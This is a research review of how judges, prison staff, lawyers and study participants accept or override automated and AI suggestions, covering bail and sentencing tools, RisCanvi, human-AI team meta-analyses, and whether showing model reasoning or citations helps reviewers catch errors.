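Most experiments on AI in legal work measure speed and quality but don't count how often people accepted something wrong. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students AI-generated summaries or highlights of legal complaints. Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, describes a trial in which 127 students completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. Each student did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview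 and two with Vincent, a legal research tool.

Williams finds that the few evaluations of legal AI also cover subjects too different to combine. One evaluation tested software that looks for false citations in legal briefs. The most sensitive system found 83% of the planted errors but flagged more correct citations than wrong ones, so a lawyer using it would have to overrule most of its warnings.

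A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota came closer to testing whether people accept bad advice. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz ran the trial, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. About 100 law students worked on an unfamiliar area of property law. Half of the design tested whether early use of AI would weaken their understanding, and it did not. Students who had used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise the law later wrote better memos without it than students who had summarised the law on their own.

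In the last task, all the students had 20 minutes to revise their own memos with Gemini. Many of the memos got slightly worse, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a post by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study. AI tended to improve the weakest students' work and sometimes harmed the strongest students' work. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or short of time. Students whose memos got worse had accepted changes they should have refused, but the trial measured the quality of whole memos, not the share of bad suggestions that students caught.

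In the largest experiment, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly divided 1,559 judges in Pakistan's trial courts into three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. Judges in the first group used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those in the second. A district with the median share of judges from the first group resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%.

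Appeals fell slightly and the quality of written judgments rose slightly, so there was no obvious loss of quality. But a mistake is appealed only if a party notices it and can afford to challenge it, and a well-written judgment can be based on a wrong statement of law. More encouragingly, the usage logs show that judges with the specific training asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to verify, and more often used the tool to improve or summarise text.

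Judges have also received computer-generated predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls research on such aids "still in its infancy". It cites the first randomised trial in a working court (sample of 1,891), which found no effect on the main outcomes, and concludes that existing studies show no sign of over-reliance. That is reassuring about automation bias, but a judge who ignores the tool also misses its good advice. Judges also can't check a prediction about someone's future against the file, as they could a payment date.

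### Wrong suggestions outside law

In experiments in other fields, researchers deliberately gave people wrong suggestions to see how many they would accept. Most of the results were worse than those in Los Angeles.

In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), people did a task similar to document review, reading short texts and giving each one of two labels. The texts were tutors' messages to pupils, and the label recorded whether the message was effective praise, which credits a pupil's effort and avoids generic phrases like "good job". The 95 participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public. Each judged 20 messages without AI and 20 with labels from GPT-4, as well as other sets with explanations. The researchers chose the messages so that four of every 20 AI labels were wrong.

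The published averages make it possible to separate the messages with correct labels from those with wrong ones:

| Share judged correctly | Tutors alone | Tutors with labels | Public alone | Public with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the AI labelled correctly | 75% | 79% | 78% | 87% |
| Messages the AI labelled wrongly | 48% | 34% | 46% | 25% |
| All messages | 70% | 70% | 71% | 74% |

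Without seeing the AI's labels, the tutors and the public correctly labeled only about half of the messages the AI got wrong. Seeing the wrong labels lowered the tutors' accuracy on these messages by 14 percentage points and the public's by 22. These drops are a better estimate of over-reliance than Chen and colleagues' measure, which counts every AI error people accepted, including those they would have made alone.

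The tutors caught more of the wrong labels than the public did, but they also overturned about 21% of the correct ones, compared with 13% for the public. As a result, the labels barely improved the tutors' overall accuracy. Accepting every label would have scored 80%, which neither group reached. Experts who trust their own judgment have some protection against the model's errors, but they also reject correct labels. This matters because law firms usually assign review to people with relevant training and assume that training makes them better at choosing when to override.

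In a mammography study, radiologists at every level of experience were much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

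Even the best group misjudged more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. These percentages compare readings with correct and wrong suggestions, not readings with and without suggestions, so some of the images may have been difficult anyway. The researchers also made up the suggestions, which were wrong on 30% of images, and few hospitals would keep a product with that error rate.

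*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another medical study that did have an unaided baseline. In it, 223 health professionals made simulated diagnoses and were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. Correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, presumably in terms of odds, since a probability can't exceed 100%.

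Several differences could explain why the law students did better than the radiologists or the people labelling praise. The students could follow a link from each quote to a page and compare a date or an amount. A radiologist who doubts a grade can only look at the same image again, and whether praise is effective is partly a matter of opinion. The participants in the praise experiment spent only six or seven seconds on each message when they saw the AI's label. If ease of checking explains the difference, reviewers of debt files should catch more errors than reviewers deciding whether an email seeks legal advice. No experiment has compared the two directly.

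### Do reviewers improve on the model?

The law students' slight gain over the assistant alone could be chance, but results from other fields suggest that even this much is unusual.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared tasks with different scoring systems using *Hedges' g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. If people with AI average 80 points, people without it average 75, and the standard deviation is 10, g is 0.5.

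People working with AI did better than people working alone (average g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23). For tasks in which people chose between fixed options, as they do when classifying documents, g for the second comparison was −0.27.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, working together beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). The analysis includes a study that used the same screen design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

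| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no sound basis for overriding the AI. If so, a privilege lawyer who knows the client's staff should improve on a model that lacks that information, while a temporary reviewer who doesn't know the case might make a good model's results worse.

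In Los Angeles, the assistant was better than the unaided students, so the average pattern would predict a loss. The students avoided one, perhaps because they and the assistant made different mistakes and the students could settle disagreements by checking the cited pages.

Doctors also gained little from working with a model that outperformed them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

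Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis predate modern language models, but the results for newer ones are similar overall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 when the experiments with the most extreme results are excluded.

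AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for this analysis. A model from a different company checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the later decisions about which papers to include. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers checked equally small samples themselves. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average can predict what will happen in a particular law firm.

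Each experiment compares the combined result with the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was higher. Because both scores are uncertain, picking the higher one tends to favour the baseline. The comparison also assumes that letting the AI work alone is an option. Where the law requires a person to decide, as it does for the Santa Clara deeds, the more relevant result is that people usually do better with AI than without it.

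*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), a reanalysis of the 2024 data, points to feedback as one possible improvement. In most of the original 74 papers, participants were never told whether their decisions were right. Studies that gave this feedback tended to have better combined results. When participants saw the AI's explanations, the human and AI together beat either alone on average if participants also received feedback, but fell short if they didn't.

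Document reviewers usually aren't told when a label they accepted was wrong. A legal team could give them this feedback by sharing the results of planted errors and blind second reviews. The reanalysis can't establish that feedback caused the improvement, because the studies it compares differed in many other ways. A team could test this by giving feedback to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and comparing the two groups' catch rates and false override rates.

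## How often do judges, officials and lawyers override automated suggestions at work?

In courts and prisons, the share of automated suggestions that people override ranges from about 1% to more than 50%. Most of these figures concern risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date or commit another crime. These scores predict conduct rather than label documents, and they usually come from a simple points formula instead of a language model. But researchers have studied how judges use them in real cases, something the experiments with law students can't show.

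### Bail decisions in Wisconsin

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether the person can go free on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or has to pay cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

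Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from a trial in which chance determined whether the judge saw this recommendation. When judges saw it, they followed it in 75.5% of cases, which is an override rate of 24.5%. When they did not see it, their decisions still matched it 69.9% of the time. (*Man and machine* reports that judges followed the recommendations they saw 70% of the time, but that is the figure for the cases in which they did not see them.)

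Showing judges the recommendation cut the share of cases in which they disagreed with it from 30.1% to 24.5%, a drop of less than one fifth. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened without the tool. A log of overrides would have recorded only the 24.5%, which isn't enough to work out how much the tool influenced the judges.

Measuring accuracy was harder, because nobody can observe how a person who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. The random assignment gets around this because, on average, both groups contain the same number of people who would miss court on a signature bond. If 60 people in the first group receive signature bonds and miss court, but only 50 in the second group do, the judges in the second group must have given cash bail to ten more people who would have missed court. Comparing the total number of cash bail orders then shows whether those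 judges also imposed cash bail on more people who would have turned up.

Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. They also estimated that the tool would have done worse than the judges if it had decided alone, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without bail. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse. Frequent overrides were sensible here because accepting every recommendation would have led to more mistakes.

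### Bail decisions in a mid-Atlantic city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large American city, which they do not name. The judges there saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and overrode 18% of them. In both places, the override rate depended heavily on what the tool recommended:

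| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | Dane County, tool hidden | Dane County, tool shown | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 30.1% | 24.5% | 18% |
| Tool recommended signature bond or release | 14.9% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Tool recommended cash bail or detention | 56.7% | 48.4% | 54% |

Judges rejected about half of the harsh recommendations, but only about one in eight or nine of the lenient ones. The overall override rate is lower in the city mainly because only 16% of its algorithm's recommendations were harsh, compared with 35% in Dane County. If Dane County's tool had recommended cash bail in only 16% of cases, and judges had rejected each kind of recommendation at the same rate as before, their override rate would have been about 17%. For the same reason, legal teams that compare reviewers or matters should calculate separate override rates for "privileged"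 and "not privileged" suggestions.

The comparison between the two places is rough. In Dane County, an override is an order that differs from the recommendation, while in the city, whether a case counts as an override depends on whether the defendant went free. If the algorithm there recommends release and the judge sets money bail, the case counts as an override only if the defendant can't pay.

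Angelova and colleagues also tested whether the overrides improved decisions. They compared the share of each judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested again with the share expected if the algorithm had released the same proportion of people. Keeping the proportion equal matters because lenient judges usually see more misconduct simply by releasing more people. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved, the researchers relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released almost everyone at a given level of risk, so the researchers could use their cases to see how similar people behaved when free.

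On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a supervisor could not have used override rates to identify the better judges. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little weight to aggravating factors in the report. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. In a survey, they placed more importance on demographic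 factors such as race, while the better judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Both groups had similar years of experience.

These results depend on estimates of how people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released. Without any assumptions about that behavior, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. The estimates are also too imprecise to rank individual judges. However, Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they changed the estimation method and when they counted only missed court dates or only new crimes.

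The Wisconsin tool did worse than judges and the city's algorithm did better than most of them, but the two studies measured different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as they stood, including how often the tool recommended cash bail. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked people by risk. A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail too often. Judges who override such a tool may improve the result by imposing bail less often, even if they are worse than the tool at identifying dangerous defendants.

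### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. A score below a fixed cutoff produced a recommendation to divert the offender from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion, which implies an override rate above 50%.

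The recommendation still influenced judges. Offenders just below the cutoff are much like those just above it, so a sudden change in sentencing at that point is probably due to the recommendation. Those who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate fell by almost 14 percentage points where the algorithm's recommendation changed from release to detention. A tool can therefore affect many decisions even when people often reject its advice.

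Judges in Virginia often departed from the tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Young offenders had high scores because age is a strong predictor of crime, but courts traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the tool, young defendants' probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The judges may have agreed that a 20-year-old was likely to reoffend and still thought prison was wrong. In that case, the override was neither a correction of the prediction nor a mistake. In the final version of their paper (2024), Stevenson and Doleac describe the departures as systematic and suggestive of "alternative objectives".

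Judges sometimes used their discretion in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants. They were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black, and that the tool widened racial disparities in release.

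The Virginia tool produced no robust reduction in reoffending and did not change the overall rate of incarceration for nonviolent offenders. Its influence seemed to fall over time, which Stevenson and Doleac interpret as a sign that judges did not find it useful. If people gradually stopped thinking for themselves as they got used to a tool, one would expect its influence to rise.

### Prison assessments in Catalonia

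The lowest override rates come from Catalonia, in Spain, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, harm themselves, be violent in prison or break the conditions of temporary leave. Psychologists, social workers and other staff rate up to 43 factors, such as drug use and family support, and a formula turns the ratings into a risk level. A staff member called a validator then confirms or changes the risk level. When a prisoner applies for parole, the judge receives the final risk level as part of a longer report.

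Jordi Camps, the official in charge of rehabilitation, has given two estimates of how often staff agree with the tool. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports his estimate that the result matches the validators' decision in at least 95% of cases. He told El País that staff change the result in 1% of cases (Pascual (2021), in *RisCanvi*, reports the interview). Both figures are spoken estimates, not published counts, and Camps works for the department that runs the tool.

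Even if the estimates are right, they measure something different from a judge's override. The Catalan figures count changes to the risk level, whereas an American judge leaves the score alone and makes a different decision from the one it suggests. Catalan staff can do that too. Marian Martínez, a psychologist in the prison service, told El País that a high-risk prisoner may still go out, perhaps on shorter leave or with an electronic tag. Neither decision would count towards the 1%. Staff also rate the factors before the formula runs, so the result partly reflects their own opinion. If they expect a prisoner to be high-risk, they may mark a doubtful factor as present, and then they would have no reason to override the result.

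High accuracy doesn't explain why staff rarely change the results. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi, found that the full assessment gave a low or medium rating to 72% of the people who went on to reoffend violently and a high rating to about 10% of those who did not. At the audit's reoffending rate of roughly 5%, the tool would miss about 36 of the 50 people who reoffend in a group of 1,000 prisoners, and rate about 94 of the other 950 as high-risk. If staff changed 1% of the results, they could correct at most ten of these 130 or so. But they can't know at the time which ten to change, and a "medium" rating isn't necessarily wrong because the prisoner reoffends. The low rate of changes is therefore weak evidence that staff are careless.

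*El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias* (Alemán Aróstegui, 2023) draws on 20 interviews with people who use or encounter RisCanvi, including ten staff from two prisons. All ten complained that it added to their workload and that they had too little time to complete it properly. Decisions on leave, parole and changes of prison regime can't go ahead without a completed assessment, so staff are under pressure to finish it. One interviewee said that people "automate" the process to survive. Some had started using the tool before receiving any training. Most still found it useful for collecting and organising information. The interviews were not a representative sample, and the complaint about automatic work concerned the whole process, not only the final rating.

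Accepting the tool's view may sometimes be right. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) asked people to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison, then showed them the estimate of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi and let them revise their answers. Accuracy was measured as the chance that a person who did return had received a higher score than one who did not, where 50% is no better than guessing. In a group of 25 professionals, accuracy rose from 64% to 77% among those who saw the tool's estimate as a percentage, but only to 67% among those who saw a score relative to other prisoners. The professionals valued the tool for double-checking difficult cases but did not want a fully automated system. The test used only 11 cases, and the participants' decisions affected nobody.

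Castillo Ocaranza, one of the researchers, describes RisCanvi as about as accurate as human experts and generally more lenient. If staff would have been harsher on their own, they probably accept some ratings they would not have chosen, since they change only 1% of results. That could benefit prisoners whose risk staff tend to overestimate.

### Surveys of lawyers

Figures for lawyers are much less precise. Paragon Legal, a legal staffing company, surveyed more than 250 legal professionals about AI in companies' legal departments. Two-thirds said they had needed to override or correct legal information from AI, according to ABA Journal's *Nearly half of in-house legal professionals report internal conflict because of AI*.

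This figure counts people, not suggestions. A lawyer who once corrected a wrong date counts the same as one who rejects half of what the software produces. If every lawyer overrides a share p of suggestions, and each has received n of them, the proportion who have overridden at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If lawyers override 1% of suggestions, about two-thirds of them will have made at least one correction after 110 suggestions. If they override 10%, it takes ten or eleven. The survey result fits either rate and can't show how many wrong suggestions the lawyers accepted.

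In a survey reported by ABA Journal, only one in five respondents placed high trust in AI-generated legal work, yet about a quarter said their departments had fully automated document classification. ABA Journal doesn't say whether anyone checks the labels. If nobody does, the override rate for those documents is zero, even if the lawyers distrust the AI.

The published accounts of the Clayton Utz and Santa Clara reviews don't include how often attorneys overrode the model. A firm could calculate its own override rate by comparing the model's saved predictions with the attorneys' final labels, unless it had mass-tagged the documents.

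### Why the rates differ

The tools' accuracy explains little of the variation in override rates. *Man and machine* cites a review in which American pretrial tools scored between 64% and 73% on the measure that Portela and colleagues used. The Dribia audit gives RisCanvi 65% for general reoffending and 68% for violent reoffending on the full assessment. The tools rank people about equally well, but their reported override rates differ by a factor of more than ten.

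Professional independence matters more. A judge has the authority to reject a recommendation and may have good legal reasons to do so, such as an offender's youth. Validators in Catalonia have a narrower task because they confirm a risk level, and the decision about the prisoner comes later. Document reviewers fall somewhere between the two. An attorney can reject a suggested label, but a contract lawyer applying a client's written instructions has less freedom than a judge and less standing to dispute the result.

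Heavy workloads probably encourage reviewers to accept suggestions, as the Catalan interviews suggest, but they don't guarantee it. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode 18% of recommendations, even though they generally made their decisions from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The default may also matter, because a busy validator can leave a rating as it is, while a bail judge has to make an order in every case, whether or not she agrees with the tool.

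Fear of blame is harder to measure, but several studies have found signs of it. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have reoffended. A low risk score may protect a judge from blame. This could explain why sentences for sex offenders in Virginia became shorter on average after the state adopted a tool that could only recommend longer ones.

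Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?*, an article from the same bank, that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. This fits Albright's explanation that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge.

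Public scrutiny can also make judges follow harsh advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Fear of blame is not the only influence, though, because bail judges usually reject about half of the harsh recommendations they receive.

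Blame could affect attorneys in a similar way. If an attorney changes the model's "privileged" label to "not privileged" and is wrong, she alone will have to explain the disclosure. If she accepts a wrong "not privileged" label, she can at least say that the software suggested it. This would probably make attorneys reluctant to remove a "privileged" label, even when they doubt it. A team could test this by comparing override rates for the two labels on documents whose correct classification it already knows.

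### The dispute over over-reliance

*Man and machine* finds no sign that judges over-rely on automated suggestions, citing their frequent overrides and the declining influence of the Virginia tool. It argues that these findings should reduce fears of automation bias among lawyers. Its sources come overwhelmingly from the United States, and it calls for more research on how override behaviour changes over time.

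*El Estado algorítmico* argues that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice. Its subjects include RisCanvi and VioGén, a Spanish police tool for assessing the danger to victims of domestic violence. It relies on legal sources, technical assessments and institutional documents, and does not measure how many errors officials catch. Gemma Galdón, whose consulting firm was preparing its own audit of RisCanvi, told El País that if officials may decide how much weight to give the result, some will trust the software more and simply validate it.

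The American studies show that judges do not approve every recommendation, but they are less reassuring about whether decisions improve when a recommendation changes a judge's mind. In Dane County, judges' decisions moved towards the tool's recommendations without becoming more accurate, so any good changes were roughly offset by bad ones. Judges seeking re-election also deferred more, with no clear benefit.

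A judge who ignores a risk score may be following someone else's suggestion rather than weighing everything independently. *Man and machine* cites a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

The worries about Catalonia concern people who, unlike judges, have to complete large numbers of assessments before a case can move forward. Contract lawyers who must label every document in a batch are in a position closer to theirs than to a judge's, so the American findings are a poor basis for assuming that document reviewers will be equally independent.

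### Risk scores and document labels

A judge can't verify a risk score from the case file because it predicts what someone will do, whereas an attorney can often check a document label by reading the document. Even later, the prediction can be checked only for people who were released.

Easier checking should make overrides more accurate, but not necessarily more frequent. The law students in Los Angeles overrode at most 14% of the assistant's suggestions, a lower rate than in either bail study. A perfect reviewer would have overridden only the 7.4% that were wrong. No similar target exists for judges, who may reasonably reject an accurate prediction because the law gives them other goals.

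Some labels are more like bail decisions, because an attorney can't judge them from the page alone. An attorney who knows that Tom Okafor is the company's lawyer can correct the label on Dana Ruiz's email, much as the best bail judges used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. But most of the judges also had extra information, and their overrides still made the decisions worse. An attorney who knows the client well may likewise override a correct label because a familiar name or an alarming phrase seems more important than it is.

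## Does showing the model's reasoning help reviewers catch its mistakes?

Experiments only partly support the idea that showing a model's reasoning helps reviewers catch its mistakes. The reasoning might help an attorney notice a weak argument behind a wrong label, or drop a mistaken objection to a right one. But explanations have often made people more likely to accept a suggestion whether it was right or wrong. They have helped most when people could quickly check them.

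### What screens call reasoning

"Reasoning" on a review screen can mean a rationale, the model's working or citations. A *rationale* is a short argument for the label, such as "In-house counsel is advising a manager on a duty to warn customers." It can direct the attorney to the fact that matters, but a language model can write an equally smooth argument for the opposite label. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) cites a study of a Chinese court where judges first decided the outcome and then asked a model to justify it. A judge can learn little from such a justification about whether she chose correctly, because the model would have written an equally polished one for the other side.

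The *working*, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes step by step before it answers. It may contain the exact line where the model went wrong, for example by mistaking Tom Okafor for an engineer. But it can be long, and may take more time to read than the email.

*Citations* are passages from the document that the software quotes beside the label or highlights in the text. The attorney can check them against the original instead of relying on the model, but they don't include anything the software overlooked.

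The Los Angeles assistant shows a rationale and citations. Worledge and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had linked free-form explanations to over-reliance, and verifiable evidence to less over-reliance. Their trial can't confirm that the citations helped, because it only compared students who had the assistant with students who didn't. A third group that saw only the labels would have shown what the citations added.

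### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). For the reviews, people judged whether each one was positive or negative. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each version of each task. They picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the LSAT. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's suggestion and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation.

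For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the label. For the LSAT, it was an argument of one or two sentences. One of the researchers condensed the arguments for correct answers from a preparation book, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at similar length, so style gave readers no clue that a suggestion was wrong.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's suggestion and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw highlighting. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out.

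The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes unaided and learned to rely on the AI less because they found out after each review whether they had been right. Attorneys seldom get such feedback, and a rationale for a privilege label is more like the LSAT arguments than like highlighted words.

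### Checking has to be cheaper than doing the work

In many of these experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone, so people had little reason to check it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) varied that effort in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong on one maze in five. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

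On small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze that size. Directions in words ("left, up, right") didn't help, because people had to trace them on the maze themselves. In a trial with 15 people, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

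A simple inequality captures the trade-off. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, L is the cost of the mistake and c is the cost of checking. Suppose one suggestion in 100 is wrong, each mistake takes ten hours to repair, and checking always reveals it. Checking is then worthwhile if it takes less than six minutes. If the model improves to one error in 1,000, the limit falls to 36 seconds. As models get better, the evidence on the screen has to become quicker to check, or attorneys will have good reason to skip it.

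Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They sorted 29 earlier results by whether, in their judgment, the explanation allowed verification. In the five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, suggestions and confidence scores without explanations also produced a gain.

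The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were public. They also count a quiz experiment among the five successes, while Bansal and colleagues list it among the studies in which the AI would have done better without people.

A quote can establish when a debtor last made a payment, but it is less likely to establish whether an executive showed "reckless disregard" of a rule. Koenecke and colleagues add that some legal concepts are expressed across a whole document rather than in a single sentence or paragraph.

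### Sources and highlighting

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of explanations from that of sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT, then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called "Theta". The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. This let them control whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither.

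Explanations made people more likely to follow the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people less likely to follow wrong answers and more likely to follow right ones, though the increase for right answers was smaller than with explanations. People also followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. Explanations and sources both made people more confident in their final answers, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that she checked the model's answer.

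The citations shown to an attorney should be at least as easy to check as Theta's links to web pages, because they point to a document she already has. The study therefore gives some support to the Los Angeles design, but it also suggests that the rationale beside the quotes could make the quotes less effective.

In law, Nielsen and colleagues tested highlighting and summaries in their experiment with 206 students from nine American law schools. They used a commercial tool that writes a one-sentence summary of a legal complaint and can shade each word of the complaint by how much it influenced the summary. The researchers randomly gave students the summary, the shading, both or neither. Each student then answered questions about three complaints, with the full text on the screen throughout.

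Students with only the shading took 941 seconds on average, 29.7% less than the 1,338 seconds taken by students without AI. Summaries alone saved no time. Students with both were slower than those with only the shading, but the evidence for that difference is weak. Average accuracy was between 85.4% and 87.7% in all four groups. The test for equal accuracy could rule out only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so the shading might have had a smaller effect on accuracy.

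The experiment can't show whether shading helps people catch mistakes, because the researchers used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had rated ready to publish. In an earlier study of the same tool, two legally trained employees checked the AI's summaries for correctness, and shading cut their average time from 148 seconds to 83. They also said shading increased their trust in the summaries. Nobody measured how many errors they missed, so the shading may have made checking easier or led them to check less.

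### Errors in the model's working

People find some errors in step-by-step reasoning much more easily than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a picture and description of a social situation, together with a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, write sound reasoning for 400 situations. They left some of it intact, and in the rest they removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Each person saw one example and said whether it contained a factual or logical error:

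| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error | Average agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step or fact | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

When the reasoning was sound, about one person in six still reported an error. A missing step raised that rate by 24 percentage points, and a contradiction raised it by more than 50. People who saw reasoning with a missing step agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who saw sound reasoning.

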